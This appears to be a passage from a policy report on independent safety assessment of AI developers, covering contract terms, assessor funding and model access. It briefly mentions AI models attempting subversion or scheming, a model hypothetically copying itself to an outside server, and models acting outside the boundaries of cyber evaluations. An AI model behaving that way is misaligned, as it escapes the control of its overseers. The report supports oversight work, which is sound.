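4. The developer does not retaliate over unflattering findings, whether by lawsuits or by cutting off funds.
5. The assessor gets access equal to that of the developer's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

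The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several organisations that would benefit from contracts on these terms. But the letter's terms would also restrict assessors, by excluding any that do a lot of other business with the developer.

The letter offers AEF-1, the Forum's own standard, as an example of terms the field could adopt. The Forum counts METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 and SecureBio's published principles among the standard's early uses. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI. A common format lets readers compare assessments. However, an assessor can adopt the standard and still not get the terms it sets out, as SecureBio's four days with Astra showed.

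The Apollo pilot, announced on 16 November, gives the assessor more than OpenAI's 2025 terms did and less than the Forum's letter demands. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Mowshowitz records that Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo gets relevant code and datasets, reinforcement learning results with any existing reasoning and reward records, and the ability to query intermediate versions of models.

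Seven weeks earlier, Apollo Research had argued that meaningful outside testing requires the same access an employee has. It accepted much less access for the pilot and called the result an ambitious first step. The pilot also builds on Apollo's earlier joint work with OpenAI, which included stress-testing the company's anti-scheming training, so Apollo may have to judge methods it helped develop or test. Apollo's general rules, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), bar anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, but cover a researcher's attachment to earlier results in less detail.

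In remarks quoted by ITPro, OpenAI justifies the programme by arguing that independent public reports give people a clearer view of how developers manage risk, and that inside access helps assessors find failures the company had not anticipated. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's frontier assurances work, told critics that the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims.

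The restrictions also have a rationale. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* mentions that AI companies worry assessors' staff could carry proprietary information to rivals. The worry is plausible, since Apollo also assesses Meta's models.

### Weak and strong wording

The table gives two versions of each clause. The deadlines in it are illustrations.

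| Clause | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The developer decides which models, periods and records are relevant. | The contract lists claims, models, training stages and dates. Any change needs both signatures. |
| Editorial control | The developer must approve the report. | The assessor decides what the report concludes. The developer may comment and point out errors. |
| Confidentiality | Everything the assessor learns is secret, including its own results and the contract. | Only listed kinds of information are secret, for a fixed period. The contract is public. |
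| Redaction | The developer may remove whatever it considers sensitive and has no deadline. | The developer may cut only on listed grounds, gives a reason for each cut and has 15 working days. |
| Disclosure of limits | The assessor may not mention redactions or refused requests. | The assessor must report every redaction and refusal and explain its effect on the conclusions. |
| Staff statements | Staff need permission to talk, and the assessor may not use what they tell it. | The assessor may talk privately to any relevant employee and publish the substance without a name. |
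| Board contact | The assessor takes concerns to its contact person. | The assessor may approach the board directly, and the board gets the full report. |
| Serious danger | The assessor tells the developer and waits. | The assessor must tell the board at once, and a named public agency if the danger remains after 72 hours. |
| Liability | The assessor pays for any loss that the developer traces to the report or a leak. | The developer may not sue over honest findings, and liability for accidental leaks has a cap. |
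| Retaliation | The contract has no clause on it. | The developer may not punish the assessor, or staff who answer its questions, for an unwelcome finding. |
| Termination | Either side may stop at any time, and unpublished work stays secret. | The developer may stop early only for listed causes. The assessor may publish its work so far and explain why it ended. |

### Scope and changes to it

A fixed scope has drawbacks for both sides. After signing, the developer might have to hand over records of a model that has since become far more sensitive. The assessor might discover partway through that the important evidence is in a system the contract doesn't list. An agreed default therefore helps, for example that any record relevant to a claim is in scope unless the contract excludes it by name.

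Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo's access in the pilot covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, although it promised not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

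This clause led to a dispute within three weeks. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might be unable to reach a conclusion about the models or the safeguards. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

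No one can tell who is reading the scope clause correctly without seeing it. OpenAI's announcement promises access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for the first stage. The plural "models" seems inconsistent with a scope of one model, if Meinke describes it accurately. But "selected" may leave the choice to OpenAI, in which case a narrow selection would be unhelpful but not a breach. Grossman and Hart's point about ownership applies here, since the company that holds the records also decides what the contract leaves unspecified.

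If the scope of an assessment narrows, the claim should narrow too. "Training did not incentivize subversion" covers a model's whole training. If Apollo sees only part of that training, it can support a claim about that part at most. A contract could require the developer to restate each claim to match the access it actually gave. This would put almost no burden on an honest developer and would stop a dishonest one from advertising a broad claim based on narrow evidence.

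### Editorial control and confidentiality

Under the 2025 excerpts, OpenAI could refuse to approve a whole publication. The pilot is a substantial improvement because it lets Apollo publish independent conclusions. A developer that gives up approval risks a report with mistakes, since it often knows better than the assessor what a puzzling log entry means. A right to comment addresses most of that risk. Without developer approval, the assessor can also no longer blame the developer's lawyers for a vague passage.

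A confidentiality clause can give a developer back the control over publication that it gave up in an editorial clause. The 2025 excerpts treat outputs of a "non-public" model as confidential, and a model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the proposed publication date. If OpenAI never releases a model, results about it could stay secret for a long time. One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within weeks. Outsiders also have the least chance to examine for themselves the models that a company uses only internally.

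Secrecy about the contract itself is harder to defend. A company may need to protect its training methods, but it can say who approves a report without revealing them. OpenAI has moved in this direction with its November announcement, which sets out protocols for dispute resolution, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually delays a person's move between two employers with competing interests. It addresses the worry about rivals more directly than a gag on findings does, but it makes hiring harder for the assessor.

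### Redaction, and the right to say that it happened

The Forum's signatories would allow redaction only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. A developer can describe almost anything about its training as intellectual property, so the strictness of this limit depends mostly on which interests count as "critical".

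Under the pilot, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This rule depends on OpenAI's motive, which is hard to prove. Suppose Apollo finds that a monitor missed 40% of staged attacks. Publishing that number would embarrass OpenAI and help attackers, so OpenAI could ask to remove it for either reason, and the request would look the same. The contract would protect readers better if it required OpenAI to give a reason for each cut and let a neutral person, chosen in advance by both sides, read the passage and decide, although OpenAI would then have to trust one more outsider with its secrets.

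The developer's review of the draft needs a deadline because a long delay can do as much damage as a deletion. Few people will care about a report on a model that has already been replaced. But the developer also needs enough time to read the draft properly. A team given three days to review 200 pages may well cut too much as a precaution.

Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it could not assess. It calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI has not always granted them. CNA reports that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions in their pilot review at OpenAI in July and August, unlike in some previous evaluations.

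Disclosure would protect readers better if it were a duty as well as a right.

 

If the contract only permits the assessor to disclose redactions, the assessor can stay quiet about them, for instance because it hopes the developer will hire it again. Readers of a report that mentions no redactions then can't tell whether there were none or the assessor didn't disclose them. If the contract requires the assessor to disclose every redaction, a report that mentions none is evidence that the developer made none.

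The disadvantage for the developer is that some readers will assume the worst about each gap. A notice can also reveal something about the omitted material, so the parties may want to agree on general labels such as "evidence on monitor coverage".

### What employees tell the assessor

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Follow-up on confidential matters goes through the company. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

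The pilot also lets Apollo publish something it learned from an employee only if Apollo can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo can check the logs for the gap and publish it if the logs confirm it. If those logs are out of scope, Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that Apollo had a question about the monitor, but perhaps not that it had been off.

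There is a fair case for attestation because employees misremember things and talk about systems they don't work on, and a company has reason to object if a casual remark is published as a finding. The company would also find it harder to explain away a false attestation than an engineer's vague answer. But if the list of approved contacts is short, requesting an attestation may show management who talked.

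Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale objects for a different reason, saying that employees who talk to assessors "help you find your blind spots." An assessor can't request an attestation about a problem it has never heard of, and a company that picks the witnesses may leave out the person who knows about it, even without meaning to. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the list. That helps when the assessor already knows whom to ask for. The candid one-on-one conversations that the Forum demands would help more, but they would take staff time and increase the risk of leaks.

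### The board and serious danger

An assessor that can complain only to its contact person depends on the judgement of someone whose colleagues may be the subject of the complaint. Transluce's agreement lets it take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly, and the committee will get the unredacted findings. Managers lose some control over what the board hears, and one faction of the company may use the assessor against another. These drawbacks seem small next to the benefit of having someone senior read findings that the public cannot see.

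The contract needs a separate clause for dangers too urgent to wait for the assessor's report. Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act sets a comparable rule for financial auditors. An auditor who finds that a listed company has failed to deal with a material illegal act must report this to the board, which must notify the Securities and Exchange Commission within one business day. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send its report to the Commission. The statute also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over the report's contents.

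A contract can copy only part of this arrangement. One of OpenAI's 2025 excerpts allows the recipient of confidential information to disclose what a law or court order requires, but the recipient has to try to limit the disclosure and let the other side take part in the proceedings. The excerpt has no similar exception for dangers that the law doesn't require anyone to report, so an assessor who saw a model copying itself to an outside server might have to choose between breaking the contract and keeping quiet.

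The strong clause in the table would settle this in advance. The agency could be CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute, which already handle confidential material from developers. The developer would bear the risk of a false alarm. The assessor would take on a responsibility it might not want, because after an accident people would ask why it had not reported sooner. The parties should define the danger with examples, such as a model operating outside the company's control, since a phrase like "serious risk" would lead to an argument when the danger arose.

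### Liability, retaliation and termination

A developer with billions in revenue could ruin a nonprofit the size of METR by suing it, even if the developer lost. If the assessor has to cover any loss its report causes, it will sensibly leave out any finding it cannot prove beyond dispute. The Forum's signatories therefore ask for reasonable protection against retaliatory litigation.

Full immunity would go too far, because the developer needs some remedy if an assessor loses an unencrypted laptop. Capping liability for accidental leaks, but not for deliberate theft, gives the assessor a reason to be careful and lets an insurer price the risk.

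A developer can also retaliate without going to court, by slowing down access or declining to renew the contract. It doesn't have to give a reason for not renewing, so nobody can show that an unfavorable report was the reason. The parties could agree on several assessments at the start so that one harsh report doesn't end the work, but the developer would then be stuck for longer with an assessor that turned out to be incompetent.

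Employees also need protection, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who had worked on safety showed in October. OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information, while Balesni and Korbak said they were dismissed over their contacts with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. According to NPR, Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so talking to outsiders had been part of his job. After the dismissals, the three said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluation. Korbak later called Altman's pledge of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

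The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both may describe the same act. An employee can in good faith tell an evaluator something that the company's rules forbid sharing, which the company would call a leak and the employee would call cooperation. Listing in the contract what staff may share with an assessor would remove much of this ambiguity. The company could still punish someone who handed over model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), while someone who answered a question about a monitor would be protected. But employees are not parties to the assessor's contract and might be unable to rely on it, so the developer should put the same list in its staff policy and publish it.

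The contract's termination terms determine how much leverage the assessor has when it threatens to leave. If unpublished work stays secret after early termination, the developer can escape a bad report by stopping the assessment a week before the report is due. Giving the assessor a right to publish an exit report removes that option. Developers will want to be able to stop at once after a security breach, and the contract can allow for that by listing the causes that justify immediate termination.

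### What to insist on

Of the Forum's five conditions, OpenAI's programme best meets the second, since it admits several assessors. It meets much of the first and third, because Apollo controls its conclusions and has the right to explain its limits. It clearly does not meet the fifth. Mowshowitz includes former OpenAI safety researchers among those who found the conditions unacceptable. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what assessors investigate and can dictate different terms to each of them.

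The objection about different terms is serious, because a developer that can replace an assessor who complains with a more compliant one has little reason to keep its promises. If all assessors insisted on a shared minimum like AEF-1, the developer would gain nothing by switching, even though no developer has to sign.

An assessor that can't get every strong clause should hold out longest for the duty to disclose limits and the right to publish an exit report. It can accept less evidence, because readers can discount a conclusion if they know what is missing. Apollo had enough freedom to say publicly in early December that its pilot had been narrowed, when OpenAI still had months to widen it.

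## Paying the assessor without buying the result

An assessor can have a contractual right to publish unfavorable findings and still have a financial reason not to. In most markets for outside inspection, the inspected company chooses and pays the inspector, so an inspector known for being strict may lose clients. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the assessor's fear to CNBC: "Is my business going to dry up?"

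### A condition for honest reporting

Suppose an assessor has found a serious fault and is deciding whether to report it. If it does, it loses F, the future income that the developer would otherwise have paid. If it gives a false pass, it keeps that income but runs a risk. With probability q somebody later exposes the false pass, and the assessor then loses L through cancelled contracts, withdrawn donations or damages. The expected cost of the false pass is q × L, so an assessor that cared only about money would report the fault if

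q × L ≥ F.

Say the developer's contract earns the assessor $200,000 a year after costs. At a discount rate of 10%, F, the value of all the future years together, is $2 million. If the chance of exposure is 5%, L must be at least $40 million.

Few small assessors have $40 million to lose. If everything the assessor owns and expects to earn is worth $15 million, L cannot exceed that, and the condition holds only if the chance of exposure is above about 13%. Most people who assess AI systems presumably care about more than money, but the condition is still useful for measuring how much temptation they have to resist.

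This condition also has to hold for the person who makes the decision. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. Andersen had its entire business at stake, and lost it, but a partner who keeps a big client happy gets much of the credit for F, while L falls on thousands of colleagues.

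Softened assessments may be a bigger problem than false passes. An assessor can describe a failed safeguard as having "room for improvement", or spend its last week on an easier question. Softening like this is almost impossible to expose, so q is close to zero and even a small F may be enough to cause it.

There are therefore three ways to improve the arrangement. The funder can reduce what the assessor loses by reporting a fault, someone can make unreported faults more likely to be discovered, or the assessor can have more to lose if one is discovered. An experiment in India tried all three together.

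### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors typically charged about 24,000 rupees (some $480 at the time), well below the cost of taking the required measurements at most plants. This suggests that many auditors did not take them all.

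Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules and left the others as they were. The new rules had four parts:

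- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeats are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

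Towards the end, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors beforehand. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, which made plants look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

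Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to make a false report of this kind, which brought the rate down to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives, not from finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how far readings typically fall from their average.) Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

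### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The experiment tested the package as a whole, so it cannot show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think some parts would fail alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a central fund would not stop them from shopping for lenient ones. And without back-checks, auditors could pocket the higher fee.

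The accuracy bonus started a year later than the other changes, so there is a little more evidence on it. Auditors under the new rules reported sharply higher pollution as soon as it began. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have changed then. The bonus is compatible with the usual ban on pay that depends on findings, because auditors earned it for matching the back-check, whether the plant was clean or dirty.

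Several parts of the result depended on the regulator's power. It could close a plant that submitted no audit, although roughly 30% of the plants still submitted none in a given year. It told plants to accept an auditor they had not chosen, and it could take away an auditor's certificate, which gave auditors a large L. It also punished polluters, which is probably why the dirtiest plants cleaned up. When the regulator acted against plants at more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure warning or had their electricity cut off in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% for plants just above the limit.

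An assessor of AI developers has no such backing. A developer can agree by contract to a fixed fee, a central fund, random assignment and back-checks, but it can also refuse these terms or drop out after a bad year. So although the experiment is good evidence that incentives change what assessors report, it is much weaker evidence that honest reports alone would change how a developer behaves.

Back-checks seem the most promising part to copy. In an AI assessment, a second party could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same saved version of the model, or read a random fifth of the transcripts without seeing the first assessor's scores. The developer would have to keep the model version and the logs, and the second party would have to choose the sample after the first assessor has finished.

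Re-examination by a second party can raise q substantially. Suppose the second party re-examines one assessment in five and finds a concealed fault 80% of the time. This adds a 16% chance of exposure to the original 5%, for a total of about 20% if the two are independent. With F still at $2 million, the necessary L falls from $40 million to about $10 million. But the second party must not depend on the same developer for its income, or it will have the same reason to keep quiet. Duflo and colleagues also warn that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period.

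### How the source of money changes the condition

| Source of money | Effect on F | Effect on q and L | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee from the developer | High. Includes repeat work and any other business | No change in q. A large firm may have a larger L | The developer can choose a lenient assessor |
| Compute credits from the developer | Lower, since credits don't pay salaries | No change | Credits for the assessor's other research create dependence |
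| The assessor's own funds | No fee to lose, but access is still at risk | No change in q. L includes future funding | The work stops when the money runs out |
| Donations | As above, plus donors who dislike a finding | L grows if donors leave after an exposure | Donors have opinions and investments |
| Pooled industry fund | Low if the fund chooses the assessor | The fund can pay for back-checks and bar bad assessors | Contributors may influence the fund |
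| Insurer that bears the loss | The profit on the policy | A covered loss exposes the error, and the insurer pays for it | The largest losses exceed the cover |

### Fees from the developer, and Accenture's double role

A direct fee from the developer is the quickest way to get an assessment started. It scales with the amount of work and puts the cost on the company that creates the risk, but it also gives the developer the most influence over the assessor. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of credit ratings given to the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake, as one would expect if fees influenced ratings.

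Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is the largest current example. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's Faculty business will test models and safeguards and conduct alignment assessments, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that the agreement is not exclusive. Anthropic will add other evaluators, and Accenture will work for other developers.

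Anthropic says that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long run, and that it is paying now because the work is urgent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that it is odd for a company to pay for an evaluator while explaining that another source of funding would be better. I agree, but I would rather have a developer admit the conflict than deny it.

 

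The bigger difficulty is the joint business group the two companies already run. When Anthropic (2025) announced the partnership, it said about 30,000 Accenture professionals would receive training on Claude. Accenture therefore sells services built on the models it will evaluate. A finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt those sales even if Anthropic took the finding well.

F has to include the value of that business. If, to use made-up figures, the evaluation work were worth $2 million to Accenture and the commercial partnership $50 million, F would be $52 million, and with q at 5%, L would have to be more than $1 billion. The partnership can therefore create more of the conflict of interest than a modest fee does.

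Accenture may well have that much to lose. It advises businesses and governments on many subjects besides Claude, and a client harmed by a fault Accenture had concealed would have good reason to leave. Its size also protects it from a threat that could bankrupt a nonprofit. The Andersen case is a reason not to rely on this too heavily, since Andersen was also large and sold consulting to the company it audited. US law has since restricted the other services auditors may sell to companies they audit.

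Accenture clearly fails the open letter's condition that an assessor have no other significant business with the developer. It could still do useful technical work at Anthropic, but readers should want a second assessor without commercial ties to check its conclusions, especially the favourable ones.

### Credits and unpaid work

Testing a model can take a lot of computing. Five hundred attempts using 100 million tokens each would cost $500,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. A developer can give the assessor free tokens, often at a cost to itself well below the list price, so that the assessor can run tests it could not otherwise afford.

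Credits usually create less pressure than cash because an assessor can't pay its staff with them. If the developer provides credits only for the current assessment, they end with it whatever the result, so F doesn't rise. But if the assessor also uses the credits for its other research, an adverse report might put several unrelated projects at risk.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to its report. This is METR's standard policy for all its risk assessments, according to its website. But METR also discloses that it uses "significant free tokens" from developers for evaluations, research and engineering. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier post on the Alignment Forum, described compute credits from Anthropic, OpenAI and others at a time when METR had no formal arrangement with them for third-party evaluation.

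METR has no fee to lose, but it could lose tokens and access. An assessor of unreleased models can do little without access, so a developer can pressure an unpaid assessor as well as a paid one by threatening to exclude it. Refusing payment also doesn't guarantee an assessor control over the text. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final version.

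OpenAI supports outside work through fees and credits. It gives METR tokens but pays it no fee, while Epoch AI's *Support us* lists OpenAI as a client of the research group. The engagements include developing FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, and a 2026 audit of its data. Epoch AI may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. A public list like this doesn't reduce F, but it lets readers look harder at a result that favours a client. It would be more useful if it gave the amounts and the share of Epoch AI's income that each client provides.

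There is still a reasonable case for paying assessors. An assessor that works for free needs other funding, so a field of unpaid assessors would contain only those with generous backers. A developer may also take unpaid work less seriously, or treat each request for data as a favour. METR can afford its policy because donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, according to CNBC.

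An assessor can also raise money from investors. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August. But investors expect a return, and if the assessor's most likely customers are AI developers, investor funding only delays the conflict of interest.

### Donations

A donor can pay for an assessment that no developer would commission, and can support an assessor through a year when every developer is angry with it. METR's donors include foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds. METR also receives support from the AI Security Institute and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Having this many funding sources makes losing any one less of a threat.

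METR cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Otherwise, an executive could privately give money that the company may not. Critics still question its independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who object to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The ban on employee donations doesn't by itself exclude donations from a developer's shareholders, and a list of donors wouldn't show friendships.

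Donors can also push in the opposite direction, because those who give out of fear of AI may be disappointed by a report that a model is fairly safe. An assessor that depended on them would lose income by reporting good news, so the condition for honesty would have to hold for false alarms as well as false passes. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. One such conclusion doesn't settle whether METR resists this pressure, but it is some evidence, since an assessor captured by worried donors would have been less likely to publish it.

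Koivula and Tlaie think donations are too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. I agree, but donations may be the best way to pay for back-checks. A back-checker needs much less money than the main assessor, and its most important requirement is independence from the developer.

With government funding, assessors would not have to depend on either developers or donors. But an assessor funded by a ministry might still hesitate to embarrass the government by criticizing a company it had just praised. Public budgets also seldom grow as quickly as the amount of assessment work.

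### A pooled industry fund

Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to contribute to a common AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, similar to the average audit fee for an S&P 500 company.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money. The Frontier Model Forum could supply the first capital and bring together the founding members. Koivula and Tlaie would also require assessors to show technical skill and good security. Assessors would move to another company after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

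The fund would reduce F because the developer would no longer decide who gets the next assignment. Suppose one contributor complains to the fund's board about an adverse report, and this lowers the assessor's chance of future work worth $2 million by only ten percentage points. F is then $200,000, and with q at 5% the necessary L is $4 million instead of $40 million. The fund could also hire back-checkers and refuse to use an assessor who had concealed a fault.

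This proposal is the closest to the central payment in Gujarat, and I find it the most convincing of the long-term options, but it has gaps. The money in Gujarat came from a study, not from the polluters, who had no seat on any board. Under this proposal, the biggest contributors could threaten to leave, and if there are only five or six of them, each threat matters. Requiring several years of contributions in advance would help.

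The 0.05% rule may also burden developers unevenly. A developer that owns its data centres has large capital spending, while one that rents the same computers from a cloud provider may have little. A levy on total computing costs would be fairer, but harder to check.

A fund that can choose an assessor still can't make a developer admit one. Member developers would have to agree in advance to admit whoever the fund sends, with a limited right to object to a conflict of interest. A developer that can keep rejecting assessors until it gets one it wants has kept much of its old power to choose.

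### Insurers who bear the loss

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the legal research institute LawAI, criticises proposals such as the FRONTIER Act because developers would typically select and pay the licensed organisations that certify them. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer would examine the developer, set a premium to match the risk, and pay claims from its own capital if it misjudged that risk.

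Insurers are attractive as assessors because they have a direct reason to be accurate. If a fault has a 1% chance of causing a covered loss of $500 million during the policy, overlooking it costs the insurer an expected $5 million, so the insurer shouldn't ignore it to keep a customer worth $2 million in profit. This incentive doesn't depend on anyone discovering a dishonest report, because the insurer has to pay for a covered loss either way.

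An insurer may even value safety more than the developer does. In LawAI's example of fire insurance, making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours' houses. The owner doesn't benefit from that added protection, but an insurer that covers most of the street does. LawAI's comment on California's frontier AI policy, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), adds that liability grows automatically with the risk and lets companies choose their own precautions, since they often know best what is cost-effective.

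Developers could also insure each other. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses making firms share financial responsibility for each other's catastrophic failures, which might lead them to form mutual insurers, as many large US law firms have. Each developer would then have a reason to want its rivals assessed strictly. It might also have a reason to exaggerate a rival's faults, so the insurer would need assessors who worked for none of its members.

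The main objection is that nobody knows how to price a rare catastrophe. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points to missing data on how often AI losses happen and how large they are. Suppose six developers operate for five years without a catastrophe. By the same reasoning as for 300 seeded faults, those 30 developer-years show with 95% confidence only that the yearly rate is below about 10%. The fair premium for $1 billion of cover could then be anywhere from almost nothing to $95 million a year. The uncertainty is even greater in practice because developers copy each other's methods and a new model may be unlike anything in the record.

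Caps on cover create a second problem. A fault with a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm has an expected harm of $100 million. But if the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million, which is less than the $2 million in profit from keeping the customer. The insurer therefore has much less reason to find catastrophic faults than moderate ones. A higher cap would help only up to the amount the insurer could pay before going bankrupt.

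AI losses may also arrive together, because a single fault in a model used by thousands of businesses could produce claims from all of them in the same week. CSIS suggests a staged federal backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on liability for nuclear accidents. The backstop might persuade insurers to offer cover, but it would also move the largest losses to taxpayers and give insurers less reason to look for the causes of those losses.

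An insurer can protect itself without inspecting carefully. It can exclude AI from its policies, as some insurers have begun to do, or charge every developer the same high price. Its inspection report also normally stays private, so other people would gain assurance only if the developer published the premium, the coverage cap, the exclusions and preferably the reasons for them.

Insurance therefore looks most useful for harms that are frequent enough to price, such as a company's losses when an AI agent deletes the company's records. LawAI's version also needs a legislature to make insurance compulsory, because otherwise a developer that dislikes an insurer's verdict can go uninsured.

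### An arrangement that needs no new law

A developer and an assessor who wanted to start next month could borrow from several of these models. The developer would pay a fixed sum for three years of assessments into an account that an outside trustee controls, with no refund after a bad report. The developer would name three or four assessors it could accept, and the trustee would pick one at random each year. A donor would pay a different organisation to recheck part of the work, and all parties would publish the amounts paid and any other business between them.

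If this brought F down to $200,000 and raised q to 20%, the assessor would need only about $1 million at stake for honesty to be more profitable. The developer would still choose the names on the list, and it could decline to renew after three years. Some assessors might also dislike having their income depend on an annual lottery or having a second party repeat their work. A trustee could pay each assessor a small retainer in years when it isn't drawn, provided it keeps its staff and security ready.

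## Getting access to models, records and staff

Even an honest assessor will wrongly pass a developer if the fault is in something the assessor never saw. Developers give outsiders anything from the product any customer can buy to a desk, a company laptop and most of the internal files. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that deeper access helps assessors miss fewer dangerous abilities and gives outsiders more reason to trust the result. Deeper access also gives the assessor more material that it could leak or lose, but Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage that risk with precautions that other industries already use.

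### Access to the model

An assessor can use the model through the public interface, as a customer does. This adds no security risk, and it can reveal that the product behaves differently from the version the developer tested. But refusals can hide what the model is able to do, and query limits may leave the assessor with too few results. The public will also have been exposed to any danger before the assessor finds it. Early access to the same interface solves that last problem but doesn't help with the refusals.

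Testing a model with its safeguards lowered lets the assessor find out whether it can do the tasks that the public version refuses. Suppose the public version refuses 90 of 100 hacking tasks and fails the other ten. The assessor has then learned about its hacking ability from only ten tasks, so the model could be more dangerous than it looks. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a "railfree" version.

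A model without safeguards will also help anyone who gets hold of it. Charnock and colleagues mention that a malicious assessor could use one to carry out a cyberattack. Thieves could also steal a careless assessor's credentials. In 2026 attackers stole an API key (a password that lets software query a model) from METR. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but a key to a model without safeguards would have been much more useful to them. Tests can also go wrong without any theft. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had acted outside the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations at two outside partners.

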